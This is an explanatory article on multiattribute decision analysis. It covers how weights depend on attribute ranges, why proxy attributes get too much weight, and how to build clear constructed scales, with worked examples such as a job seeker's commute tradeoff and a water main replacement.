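# Natural, constructed and proxy attributes, and why proxies get too much weight

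## What are objectives, attributes and weights?

Decision analysis is a set of methods for making difficult choices by breaking them into parts. The decision maker judges each part separately, and a rule combines the judgments. When a choice involves conflicting aims, such as low cost and safety, analysts measure how well each option meets each aim on a scale called an attribute. A natural attribute measures the aim directly on a scale already in common use, such as dollars for cost. A constructed attribute also measures the aim directly, but on a scale built for the occasion. A proxy attribute measures something linked to the aim, such as tons of a pollutant when the concern is illness. People tend to give proxies too much weight, and *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists this "proxy bias" among the errors that are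 hard to correct. Understanding why it is an error requires knowing what a weight means in decision analysis, because the ordinary sense of the word is misleading.

### Ends and means

An objective is something that a decision maker wants to achieve, with a direction, such as fewer illnesses, lower cost or a shorter journey to work. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which are useful only because they help to achieve other objectives. In the paper's example, "increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary" for a student who takes a course purely to earn more, but a fundamental objective for a student who enjoys knowing the subject. Because the same words can describe either kind of objective, the analyst has to ask the person which one they mean.

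The usual method is to keep asking "why does this matter?" until the answer is "it just does". The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) says that Clemen and Reilly, who wrote a standard textbook of decision analysis, call this question "Why Is That Important?" (WITI). The pipeline operator in JPT's *Asset Management* wants fewer operating accidents, partly because accidents interrupt the flow. Interruptions matter because they bring repair bills and lost revenue. Accidents also kill people, which matters in itself, so no further reason is needed.

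The questioning also stops when the next answer would fall outside the decision, even if it hasn't reached something the person values for its own sake. A salary is good for what it buys, so in a discussion of how to live it is a means. But a person choosing between two jobs is not also choosing how to spend the money, so she can treat salary as fundamental for that choice. Ralph Keeney, whose books set much of the field's vocabulary, wrote in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that an end within one framing of a decision can be a means within another.

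Sorting the objectives prevents what JPT's article calls double counting. Suppose the pipeline operator scores each design on both accidents and loss of life. A design that prevents a fatal accident then earns credit twice, once for the accident and once for the death, although the operator cares about the accident largely because of the death. The article recommends leaving means objectives out of the evaluation.

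### The additive model

Building a multiattribute value model takes four judgments. The decision maker defines the objectives, chooses an attribute for each, settles on a value function for each attribute, and assigns the weights.

Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a case from his own practice. Two United Nations bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, wanted to know which category of dry food (cereals, nuts, spices and so on) had the greatest overall impact, so that a standards committee could examine its microbial hazards more closely. The experts came to a two-day workshop with two objectives, one about international trade and one about the burden of disease. During the workshop they added two more, about vulnerabilities in how people consume the food and in how firms produce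 it.

People commonly start with too few objectives. Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a school, then showed them a master list of 28 objectives. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had thought of an average of 6.0 relevant objectives unaided, and they recognized another 7.6 on the list.

The experts' attribute for trade was export value in billions of dollars a year. Their attribute for disease was the number of disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death) in outbreaks since 1990. A value function turns levels of an attribute into values. On the disease scale, seeds had the lowest burden, 18.42 years, which was given a value of 0, and dried protein products had the highest, 136.44 years, which was given 100. The group chose a straight line between these two points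 so that a lost year would count the same whichever patient lost it, which gave cereals, at 72.53 years, a value of 45.9.

To combine the values, analysts mostly use a weighted sum. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give its normalized form, which in simpler notation is:

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ), with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, vᵢ is the value function for that attribute, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and wᵢ is the weight. The 0 to 100 scale in the food example is this scale multiplied by 100. The total ranges from 0 for an option with the worst level on every attribute to 1 for an option with the best level on every attribute. The formula can be used for very large problems. Smith and Dyer mention a study for the US Air Force that used 134 attributes to compare 43 concepts for military systems.

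An additive function can represent a person's preferences over three or more attributes if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, which means that the tradeoffs the person would make among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of a house buyer who likes having a park nearby and likes having a swimming pool nearby, but no longer cares much about the pool once there is a park. No fixed number of points for the pool can be right. Often, as here, the problem arises because two attributes stand in for one deeper objective (somewhere to exercise), and replacing them with that objective solves it. Sometimes, though, adding is the wrong way to combine the attributes. Health economists multiply extra years of life by the quality of those years, because an extension of zero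 length is worthless however good the health.

Value functions need not be straight lines. Morton finds their shape by bisection. For house prices between £120,000 and £220,000, the analyst asks the buyer to name a price such that a cut from £220,000 to that price is worth as much as a further cut from there to £120,000. If the buyer answers £180,000, that price gets a value of 50 on the 0 to 100 scale, and the analyst then splits each half. This buyer evidently values a £40,000 cut at the expensive end as much as a £60,000 cut at the cheap end.

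Asking someone directly for the midpoint of an attribute's range can give the wrong value for an additive model. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length (they also include consumption, which can be held fixed). Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, she would naturally say 0.6. But the additive model needs the level at which she would give up as many years to move from 0.2 to that level as to move from that level to 1. Starting from 50 years, that level is about 0.45, because she would give up 40 years for either step. An analyst who used 0.6 in an additive model could rank her options wrongly. Asking for the midpoint directly is safe only if her sense of the size of an improvement on one attribute fits an additive scale, and Smith and Dyer think many analysts assume this without noticing.

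All of this assumes that the decision maker knows what each option will bring. Under risk, analysts replace value functions with utility functions, which also capture the person's attitude to risk. Analysts usually elicit utility functions by asking the person to choose between gambles.

### Why a weight needs a range

A job seeker cares about her salary and the length of her daily commute, and would give up $200 a year to shorten the commute by one minute. That $200 is a value tradeoff, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each dollar matters to her as much as any other dollar, and each minute as much as any other minute.

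The jobs open to her have commutes of 10 to 60 minutes. Going from the worst commute to the best saves 50 minutes, which she values at 50 × $200 = $10,000 a year. If the salaries run from $50,000 to $60,000, going from the worst salary to the best is also worth $10,000. The two improvements are worth the same to her, so commute and salary each get a weight of 0.5.

Now a few better-paid jobs come up, and the salaries run from $50,000 to $100,000.

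| | Salaries of $50,000 to $60,000 | Salaries of $50,000 to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of moving from worst to best salary | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Worth of moving from worst to best commute | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Weight on salary | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Weight on commute | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Her preferences have not changed. A minute is still worth $200 to her. An attribute's weight is the value of moving from worst to best on it, as a share of the value of all such moves. The move on another attribute became five times as large, so the weight on commute fell from a half to a sixth. If every job paid $55,000, salary would get a weight of zero, however much she cares about money.

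If she leaves the weights at 0.5 each after the new jobs appear, she values 50 minutes of commuting at $50,000, or $1,000 a minute, which is five times her real rate. For example, one job might pay $80,000 with a 50-minute commute and another $65,000 with a 20-minute commute. At her real rate the first job is better, because it pays $15,000 more and avoiding the extra 30 minutes is worth only $6,000 to her. The correct weights give the first job a total of 0.53 and the second 0.38. The old weights give them 0.40 and 0.55, so she takes the wrong job.

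For this reason, analysts call a weight a scaling constant. Morton compares it to an exchange rate between currencies. He says that the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" is ill-formed, but that it makes sense to ask how much one would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) states that weights expressing only importance have no mathematical definition.

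People still assign weights by importance, without considering the attributes' ranges. Montibeller calls treating weights as "direct importance" the most common mistake in eliciting them. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand the point but go back to importance as soon as they meet attributes they think they know. They also quote Edwards and Barron, who in 1994 called SMART, a well-known weighting method, "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges. Other things being equal, an attribute with a wider range should get a larger weight, but *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found in experiments that direct ratings of importance do not follow this rule.

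### Asking for weights properly

Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements across each attribute's full range. Morton has the house buyer imagine that she is stuck with a house that is worst on every attribute: £220,000, far from the centre, without character, and only 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve one feature at a time from its worst level to its best, and the buyer says which she would choose first, which next, and so on. Suppose she ranks price first, then closeness, size and character. She then judges how much each later improvement is worth as a fraction of the first, perhaps 0.85 for closeness, 0.5 for size and 0.3 for character. Dividing each figure, including the 1 for price, by their sum of 2.65 gives weights of about 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

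A tradeoff question asks for a point of indifference, so the job seeker doesn't have to express her feelings as fractions. The analyst could ask her what salary would make a 60-minute commute as good as a 10-minute commute at $50,000. She answers $60,000. If salaries range from $50,000 to $100,000, that $10,000 rise is a fifth of the salary range. The full commute range is therefore worth a fifth of the full salary range, which gives weights of 0.83 for salary and 0.17 for commute. If salaries stop at $60,000, the same answer gives each a weight of 0.5. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most practitioners use simple methods such as swing weights and check them against a few tradeoffs. The check is useful because people may still pay too little attention to the range even when a method shows it to them.

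Both procedures rely on the attribute measuring what the person cares about, in units she understands. This holds in the job example, where the job seeker wants fewer minutes of commuting and knows what a minute is like. Many real attributes are further from what people care about. Keeney observed in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who draw up air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of various pollutants, although the people affected also care about health, visibility and jobs. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that it is often easier to measure what a power plant emits in a year than to determine the illness that results. But an analyst who then asks how much it is worth to cut emissions from the worst level to the best is asking both how bad illness is and how much illness the cut would prevent.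 The person answering may know how much she cares about avoiding illness but know nothing about the chemistry.

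## How do analysts choose between a natural, a constructed and a proxy scale?

If the power plant's analyst asked about cases of illness instead of tons emitted, that person wouldn't need to understand the chemistry. They would only have to judge how bad a case is, and a health scientist could predict the number of cases.

### Three kinds of scale

Minutes are a natural attribute for the length of a commute, because they measure it directly and everyone already uses them. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) describes a model for choosing the site of an industrial plant in Brazil, in which US dollars were the natural attribute for logistic costs.

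The client also wanted skilled labor nearby, which has no everyday unit, so the model used a constructed attribute. This was a set of labels that ran from "wide availability of skilled labor from similar production plants in the region" down to a plant that would have to train all its new employees. A house buyer who wants character could do the same, with levels from a featureless new flat to an old house with its original windows and fireplaces.

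The plant also needed planning permission. The model used a proxy for this, the number of months the authorities would take to process the application. The measure is indirect because the client wanted the permission itself, and slow processing is at most a sign of trouble getting it.

A proxy scale can use units as familiar as months or tons, so the scale alone doesn't show whether it is a proxy. Tons emitted is a natural attribute for "reduce emissions" but a proxy for "reduce illness". Chemists assessing substitutes for a hazardous substance may use each chemical's half-life in water, the time half of it takes to break down. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* gives half-life in water as an example of an attribute. Half-life measures persistence directly but is only a proxy for harm to fish, because a chemical can last a long time without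 harming them.

An analyst can turn any proxy into a natural attribute by rewriting the objective. If "reduce illness" becomes "reduce emissions", tons measure it directly. But the emissions still matter because they cause illness, and the person setting the weight still has to guess how much. The classification is useful only after the analyst has identified the fundamental objectives by asking why each objective matters.

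The vocabulary developed over about thirty years. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) reports the experiment that found proxies get too much weight. It defines a proxy as "an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective" and traces the concern about proxies to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) set out the natural, constructed and proxy kinds. Keeney and Gregory's *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) kept them and added five properties that an attribute should have, along with a decision model for choosing among the kinds. Franco and Montibeller draw two distinctions, direct against proxy and natural against constructed, but the result is much the same because they define both natural and constructed attributes as direct measures.

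### Value judgments in natural scales

The choice of a natural scale can change which option ranks higher, even though such a scale can seem neutral because it is widely used. Suppose a government can fund one of two safety programs. One would prevent 10 deaths a year, and each person saved would live 8 more years. The other would prevent 4 deaths a year, and each person saved would live 50 more years. The first program is better if the scale is deaths prevented (10 to 4), but the second is better if the scale is years of life saved (200 to 80).

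An analyst who counts deaths assumes that every death is equally bad, while one who counts years of life lost assumes that a death is bad in proportion to the time lost, which makes a death in the second group more than six times as bad as one in the first. Both scales are natural, and scientific evidence can't show which is right. The experts who ranked dry foods made this kind of judgment when they chose disability-adjusted life years. A value function can't undo the choice later, because a record of "10 deaths" doesn't include the ages.

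Totals and averages can also hide differences between groups. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a model that Keeney built with Keshavan Nair for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering and environmental consultancies. One objective in the model was better base pay, measured by percentage increase per year. Keeney and Nair considered using a separate scale for each of three groups: senior principals, junior principals and associates, and candidates for associate.

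Keeney and Nair found that the tradeoffs depended on how the groups compared. Giving up more of the firm's retained earnings to bring the candidates up to a similar level seemed reasonable if the senior groups received large raises, but less so if they received little. This violates the preferential independence that an additive model needs. Keeney and Nair kept the single scale because it was simpler, and relied on the planning committee to keep fairness in mind. But the model cannot distinguish equal raises for everyone from large raises for the principals alone when the overall percentage is the same.

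### What makes a scale good

Keeney and Gregory say that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The Woodward-Clyde study, from thirty years earlier, shows several ways a scale can fail. Keeney and Nair went through twelve attributes that a committee had drawn up in 1972 and asked whether they could find a better one for each objective.

For Franco and Montibeller, a scale is unambiguous when there is a clear relationship between an option's consequences and the description of them. Woodward-Clyde's scale for formal training lacked this clarity. It counted a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and averaged over the professional staff. A firm at 2.0 might have 90% of its professionals at master's level and 5% at each of the others, or half with only a bachelor's degree and half with a doctorate. Two directors could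 give very different values to 2.0 because they had different firms in mind. To solve this, Keeney asked each person to pick the best mix of degrees for every average and then compare those mixes.

A comprehensive attribute covers every consequence that the options might have. The lowest label for skilled labor in the Brazilian model described a plant that had to train all its new employees. A site so remote that nobody would move there even to be trained would still get that label as the closest fit, so it would tie with a site that only needed a training program. A scale can also extend too far. Keeney and Nair planned to assess formal training from 1 to 3, but realized that Woodward-Clyde could not exist in anything like its present form near either end. They narrowed the range to 1.5 to 2.5. Franco and Montibeller point out that badly chosen limits distort the tradeoffs, because a weight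 measures the value of moving from one limit to the other.

The scale for work outside the United States was not direct enough. In 1972 it was the number of foreign centers that the firm covered adequately, divided by the number where it could generate relevant work. In 1974 the committee decided that the main reasons for expanding abroad were to soften the effect of an American recession and to take advantage of foreign opportunities. A firm could score well on the old scale with many foreign offices that earned very little, and a recession at home would hurt it as much as before, so the committee switched to foreign fees as a percentage of US fees.

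Management accountants call a similar requirement goal congruence. *The Use of Forecast Accuracy Indicators to Improve Planning Quality* describes two ways a measure can fail to meet it. The measure may correlate only weakly with the overall objective. For example, the number of foreign offices may be a weak indicator of protection from a recession. The measure may also represent only part of the objective, as when a count of accident deaths leaves out injuries.

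An attribute is understandable if the decision makers can interpret it and explain it to others. Woodward-Clyde had measured its ability to attract investment from shareholders by the number of shares they requested, divided by fees. Nobody could interpret this without knowing the share price. If the price doubled and the staff invested the same amount, the measure would fall by half, and a director might conclude that the staff had lost confidence in the firm. Keeney and Nair replaced the number of shares with their dollar value, and the committee later dropped the attribute because other attributes already covered it.

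Whether people can understand a scale also depends on who they are. In the river rehabilitation study *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, experts chose the attributes for measuring things like the state of the fish. According to the paper, lay people might find the objectives hard to understand, but the requirement that they be understandable was met because the model was for experts. People at a public meeting might not understand the same scales.

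Finally, an attribute is operational if people can get the information it requires and make tradeoffs with it. "Cases of illness that this plant will cause over thirty years" may fail this test because nobody can estimate the number. Analysts then sometimes drop the objective, which Franco and Montibeller mention as a possible response when information is important but unobtainable. This has the same effect as giving the objective a weight of zero, even though the illness may be the main reason for the decision.

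### When the properties conflict

The two parts of being operational can pull in opposite directions. At the power plant, tons are easy to measure but hard to value, and cases of illness are the reverse. Four possible scales for "reduce illness" show how the work shifts:

| Scale | What specialists must predict | What the decision maker must still guess |
|---|---|---|
| Tons emitted a year | What the plant emits | Where the pollutant goes, who breathes it and how ill it makes them |
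| Concentration in the air of nearby towns | Emissions and how they spread | Who breathes it and how ill it makes them |
| People exposed above a set level | Emissions, how they spread and where people live | How ill it makes them |
| Cases of illness a year | All of this, and how the body responds | Nothing about the pollutant |

The last scale is the most direct and the hardest to fill in, but someone has to predict the illness whichever scale the analyst chooses. If the analyst chooses tons because they are hard data, and specialists don't predict the illness openly, the decision maker has to do it in her head while setting the weight. She usually knows less than the specialists, and no one checks her estimate.

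Tons still have some advantages as a scale. If estimates of the illness differ by a factor of a hundred, a single figure for cases will look more precise than it is, and people who distrust the health model may reject the whole analysis. The analyst can reduce these problems somewhat by giving a range of cases. But if she lacks the time or evidence to build the health model, a proxy may be the best scale available.

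### The order in which to try them

*In This Issue* (2005), the journal's introduction to Keeney and Gregory's paper, describes their method as a systematic procedure based on common-sense logic. Franco and Montibeller recommend Keeney and Gregory's decision model to analysts and add their own order of preference, usually putting direct attributes before proxies and natural attributes before constructed ones.

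The analyst first looks for a natural attribute and checks it against the five properties. Dollars were enough to measure the Brazilian client's logistic costs. Familiarity alone does not justify using a scale that gives people no clear way to assess the options.

If no natural attribute works for the whole objective, the analyst can divide the objective into parts that are easier to measure. Illness might become asthma attacks, heart attacks and days in hospital, each with its own count. Franco and Montibeller warn against dividing too far. People also tend to give an objective more total weight when a model splits it into more pieces. Analysts call this splitting bias, and those in the river study moved from higher-level objectives to lower-level ones to avoid it.

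The analyst can also construct a scale by describing levels of the objective in words. *In This Issue* reserves constructed attributes for objectives with no appropriate existing measure. Skilled labor was one such objective because the client cared about several aspects of it, including whether similar plants nearby had already trained people.

A proxy is acceptable when these attempts have failed, for example because nobody can estimate the levels of any direct scale. The use of processing months as a proxy in the Brazilian model therefore looks questionable. A local planning lawyer could have estimated the chance of permission at each site, which is much closer to what the client wanted. Her estimate would be subjective, but so is any estimate of that chance based on processing months, and she is better placed to make the judgment. The proxy is easier to defend if the project had no one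 with her knowledge.

All of this takes time, and analysts are often reluctant to spend it. In *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, Raisbeck (1979) wrote that he and many others had more often put too little effort into choosing measures than too much. He thought it was usually worth putting in more, even if other parts of the analysis got less.

Sometimes nobody goes through these steps. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* points out that decision makers often receive a list of attributes without a chance to consider their fundamental objectives. For example, a car buyer compares cars by the engine power and fuel consumption listed on a web page. She never decided that a direct scale was impossible. The seller chose the scales, and some are proxies for objectives she has not yet thought about.

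### The Woodward-Clyde list

By 1974 Keeney and the committee had reduced the twelve attributes to ten. Keeney did not sort them into kinds, but the later definitions fit them fairly well. Here are seven of them, with the objectives stated as the firm's reasons suggest:

| Objective | Scale | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Raise base pay | Percentage increase per year | Natural |
| Cover the US market | Centers adequately covered, divided by centers where the firm could generate relevant work | Constructed |
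| Offer a broad range of services | Disciplines with a threshold capability, divided by the related disciplines that society requires | Constructed |
| Reduce exposure to a US recession | Foreign business as a percentage of US business | Proxy |
| Provide adequate pensions | Annual growth in the retirement plan's assets | Proxy |
| Gain relevant experience | Percentage of fees committed to an experience program | Proxy |
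| Develop the staff's skills | Percentage of fees spent on seminars, study sessions and the like | Proxy |

The pension scale is a proxy because the firm's actual aim was for the retirement plan and social security together to pay each participant half of his or her average salary over the last five years of work. The plan's assets could grow quickly because many new people had joined, even while each person's pension remained too small.

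The experience scale became less direct during the revision. In 1972 it had compared the staff's years of relevant experience with the years the work required. The firm then decided that it cared about the yearly increase in experience, and began measuring the money it committed to producing that increase. The firm can score better on this scale by paying more for the same courses. The yearly change in years of experience would have measured the increase itself.

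Spending had practical advantages, though, because managers know exactly how much they spend and can change it. Keeney also noted that several of the attributes were shares of fees, so the firm could use the model to look for the best way to divide its income among salaries, retained earnings, training and other uses. But spending on training counts in the firm's favor in the model whether or not employees learn from it.

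Formal training is harder to classify. The scale directly describes the degrees that people hold, but the firm did not simply want more degrees. In 1972 the committee thought the ideal average was 2.25. Keeney and Nair worked out that if a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate to reach that average. Nair chose 2.1 instead, and judged 1.5 and 2.5 to be about equally bad. An objective has a direction, so when value rises and then falls along a scale, this suggests that the scale is measuring something else. The firm probably wanted a mix of people suited to its work, and the average level of degree was a proxy for that.

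*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) draws on interviews with stakeholders about a future energy supply, arranges their objectives in a hierarchy and chooses 11 attributes. For each attribute, it lists the unit and whether people prefer a higher or lower level. Recording the preferred direction is a useful check, because an analyst who can't fill it in may have picked the wrong scale. It won't catch every proxy, because lower emissions are better whether the objective is to reduce emissions or to reduce illness.

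### What experiments say about the choice

Most of this advice is about what analysts should do. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt wrote in 2015 that they knew of no descriptive research on how an analyst's choice of attribute affects people's judgments. This is a little odd, because the same article lists proxy bias, which is one such effect. They may have been thinking of the choice of attributes more generally.

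It is unclear how far later work has filled this gap. *Attribute Identities Matter* reports an exploratory study in which untrained people rated attributes on characteristics connected with difficult tradeoffs. Their ratings fell along several dimensions, including importance and aversion to loss, emotional potential, and how hard the attribute was to think about. If these differences affect choices, changing the scale for an objective could change the decision. Testing that would require giving people the same options and objective, described on different scales. Zamanifar and Hartmann (2021) offer a framework for recommending attributes for disaster recovery, but it is prescriptive. The preference for natural attributes over constructed ones therefore seems to rest mostly on argument and practical experience, while an experiment supports the case against proxies.

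## How is a constructed scale built, and what can go wrong?

Suppose a city has to replace the water main under a street of 200 homes and wants to limit both the cost and the disruption to the neighborhood during construction. Dollars measure the cost, but disruption has no everyday unit, so the city's analyst has to construct a scale. She could describe several levels of disruption in words, as the Brazilian model did for skilled labor. She could make an index by counting several things, such as noisy days and days without car access, and combining the counts in a formula. Or she could ask the engineers to rate each plan's disruption from 1 to 10.

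### Why a bare rating is ambiguous

Rating is the quickest of these methods and usually the worst. Suppose two engineers agree that one plan will stop residents from driving to their homes for eight weeks. One thinks walking from the next street is a minor nuisance and rates the disruption 4, while the other rates it 7. Two engineers can also give the same rating while expecting different effects. A reader who sees a 6 can't tell what the engineer expected, and nobody can check after the work whether the 6 was right.

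The number in a rating mixes a forecast of what will happen to the residents with a judgment of how bad that would be, and the engineers are experts only on the forecast. Franco and Montibeller observe that quantitative attributes tend to be less ambiguous than qualitative ones, but this doesn't favor a rating over a description in words, because the rating's number doesn't count anything.

A rating is easier to defend when the person who gives it also makes the decision. A house buyer who visits each house and rates its character knows roughly what her ratings mean, though she may rate the tenth house more harshly than the first.

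### Building a scale for disruption

The analyst starts by asking residents what disruption would mean to them. They mention noise, not being able to drive home, dust, a day without water, and lost trade for two shops on the corner. She keeps an item only if it differs between the plans and no other objective covers it. Every plan produces about the same dust and needs one day without water, so neither can affect the choice. The city will compensate the shops, so the cost objective already covers their losses. She therefore keeps noise and car access.

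Her first draft has four levels: little disruption, long daytime noise, no car access, and noise at night. Each level needs cutoffs that a third party could apply, so she decides that a level applies only if at least 20 homes experience what it describes, and that work counts as loud if it reaches 70 decibels at the front of a house. If a plan fits several levels, she assigns it the worst one.

She then checks the levels against the city's five plans. Two involve digging a trench in the daytime. Digging in stages would cut off each home for three weeks, while closing the whole street would cut off every home for ten. Both plans fall under "no car access", but residents would much rather lose access for three weeks than ten, so she splits that level in two.

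| Level | What happens to at least 20 homes | Plan at this level | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the things below | Reline the old pipe from inside | 100 |
| 2 | Loud work in the daytime for more than 4 weeks | Tunnel from a pit at each end | 85 |
| 3 | No car access for 1 to 4 weeks | Dig a trench in stages | 65 |
| 4 | No car access for more than 4 weeks | Close the street and dig | 40 |
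| 5 | Loud work on more than 3 nights | Close the street and dig day and night | 0 |

The levels now cover every plan. Franco and Montibeller advise setting the limits of a scale at the best feasible level and the worst acceptable one. If the city would never allow night work, the analyst should drop the night-work plan and remove Level 5. Otherwise the weight on disruption would include the value of avoiding something that cannot happen.

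The level numbers show only the order, so the values in the last column need a separate judgment. The analyst asks the city council whether it would rather spare residents the night work (Level 5 to Level 4) or keep car access to a street that would otherwise lose it for ten weeks (Level 4 to Level 2). The council slightly prefers keeping access, so that improvement gets 45 points and avoiding night work gets 40. Further comparisons determine the differences in value between the other levels.

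If she skipped this step and spaced the levels equally, every gap would be 25 points. Suppose going from Level 5 to Level 1 is worth $2 million to the council. Ending the night work is then worth $800,000 on the council's values but only $500,000 with equal spacing. If working only in the daytime adds $600,000 to the bill because the crew and equipment stay longer, equal spacing would favor night work, even though the council would rather close the street and dig by day.

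### The clarity test

An analyst can find vague wording by asking whether someone who knew all the facts about a finished project could say which level had occurred. This is called the clarity test. "Moderate disruption with some inconvenience" fails it because the facts alone would not determine what counts as moderate.

The US Department of Energy included the test in its *Guidelines for risk-based prioritization of DOE activities* (1998), also known as standard 3023, which applied whenever the department used risk estimates to choose among activities competing for resources. Under *Guideline 1.2-- Clarity Test*, a performance measure should be clear enough that sufficient data would determine its level for every option. The guideline's example of a failure is the number of people who receive "excessive exposure", since neither word has a definite meaning. An acceptable version counts people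 whose whole-body radiation dose exceeds 200 rem. The standard had apparently lapsed by January 2015, when the department's *All Active DOE Technical Standards* (2015) did not include it.

A measure can pass the clarity test and still be poor. The number of people who receive more than 200 rem leaves out someone who receives 199, and it counts a dose of 201 the same as one of 800. Tons of pollutant also pass the test, even when the concern is illness, which they measure only indirectly.

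The levels for the water main nearly pass, but a crew digging in stages might lay steel plates over the trench each evening so that people can drive home after work. Two assessors with the same diary could disagree about whether those days count as days without car access. The analyst could settle this by counting any day on which cars cannot reach a home for more than four hours.

A scale can pass the test even if the engineers don't know which level will occur. They might give the staged trench an 80% chance of Level 3 and a 20% chance of Level 4, because bad weather might delay the work. Nobody could check a probability of "moderate disruption", because the term is too vague.

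Clear levels also make it easier to divide the work between technical experts and decision makers. The 1998 standard left policy issues to the decision makers who asked for the ranking. It also distinguished an option's level of performance from the value of that level. The Department of Energy took the difference in value between two levels to show how strongly people prefer the better one. For the water main, the engineers can predict the level, and the council can decide how much each gap between levels matters.

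### Tradeoffs hidden in an index

Described levels are coarse. A plan that cuts off 20 homes for five weeks gets the same level as one that cuts off all 200 for a year. An index can distinguish the two plans because it uses counts, but whoever writes its formula has to decide how much one kind of harm matters compared with another.

Suppose the engineers produce two detailed designs for the trench. For each design, the analyst separately totals the noisy days and the days without car access across all households. One formula adds the two counts. Another first divides each count by the highest count of its kind, so that the more common harm doesn't dominate, and then adds the results. Under both formulas, a lower total is better.

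| | Noisy days | Days without car access | Simple sum | Sum after dividing by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 600 | 100 | 700 | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 |
| Design B | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.67 + 1.00 = 1.67 |

B is better on the simple sum, but A is better on the other formula. Both formulas are defensible, and an analyst could choose either without realizing she was making a value judgment. The simple sum counts a day without car access as being as bad as a noisy day, while the other formula counts it as three times as bad, because 200 days without access count the same as 600 noisy days.

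Choosing B over A avoids 200 noisy days but adds 100 days without access, so B is better only if a day without access is less than twice as bad as a noisy day. The analyst could ask residents to compare the two. If nearly all would accept three or four noisy days to keep car access for one more day, A is better and there is no need to argue about formulas.

Dividing by the highest count also means that adding a design can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose the engineers add a third design, with 300 noisy days and 600 days without access. It is the worst of the three on both formulas, but it raises the highest access count from 200 to 600. A's total falls to 1.17 and B's to 1.00, so B now ranks above A, although neither design has changed. The 1998 standard required that adding or removing an independent activity should not affect how the others rank. The designs here are rivals for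 the same job, not independent activities, but the principle is just as reasonable for them. Dividing by fixed amounts, chosen before anyone sees the designs, avoids the reversal.

An average can also improve when a change does only harm. If 60 households have 600 noisy days in total, the average is 10. If a change then gives 40 more households 2 noisy days each, the average falls to 6.8, even though nobody is better off and 40 households are worse off. Under the standard, changing an activity for the better should never lower its rank, and an index that improves after a change for the worse has the same kind of fault.

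Often the simplest solution is to drop the index and treat noise and access as separate attributes, each with its own weight. Scales with described levels also contain tradeoffs. The water main scale, for example, puts four loud nights below ten weeks without car access, and some residents might disagree. But they can see that judgment by reading the levels, whereas with an index they would have to work it out from the formula.

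### How people distort scales

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five scaling biases, which arise when the scale people answer on doesn't match what they are judging. They give only general remedies, such as developing scales that fit what is being judged, and refer readers to Poulton's work for ways of dealing with each bias. The remedies in this table follow from how each bias works.

| Bias | What people do | Likely remedy |
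|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Underestimate large amounts and differences, and overestimate small ones | Use counts where they exist, and describe a known case near each end of the scale |
| Logarithmic response | Move in larger steps once their answers have more digits, as from 8, 9, 10 to 20, 30 | Avoid open-ended numbers, and ask people to compare differences |
| Range equalizing | Use most of the scale, however similar the options are | Fix the endpoints by description before anyone sees the options |
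| Centering | Spread their answers evenly around the middle of the range they have seen | Include finished projects from outside the current set |
| Equal frequency | Use every part of the scale about equally often | Judge options one at a time, and allow levels to stay empty |

Range equalizing is especially harmful in a weighted sum. Suppose four plans would close the street for 10, 11, 12 and 13 weeks. Engineers rating them from 1 to 10 might spread them from 2 to 9, and might use the same spread for plans of 5, 15, 30 and 50 weeks. A difference of three weeks then looks as large as a difference of 45. Disruption should get a much smaller weight when the closures differ by only three weeks, but the decision maker can't tell the range from the ratings.

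Described levels remove much of the problem, because the facts determine which level a plan gets. But the biases can return when the analyst writes the levels. She may keep splitting them only to give each plan its own, which is a form of the equal frequency bias. In the water main example, all five plans ended up on different levels, but the split between Levels 3 and 4 was justified because losing access for ten weeks is much worse than losing it for three. The biases can also affect the values. People placing five levels between 0 and 100 may space them evenly out of habit, which is why the analyst asked the council to compare improvements.

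Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that people may also judge an attribute differently depending on whether its wording describes a success or a failure. On a street of 200 homes, "180 homes keep their car access" may sound better than "20 homes lose their car access", although both describe the same outcome. An analyst who uses both kinds of wording on one scale may exaggerate the gap between two levels.

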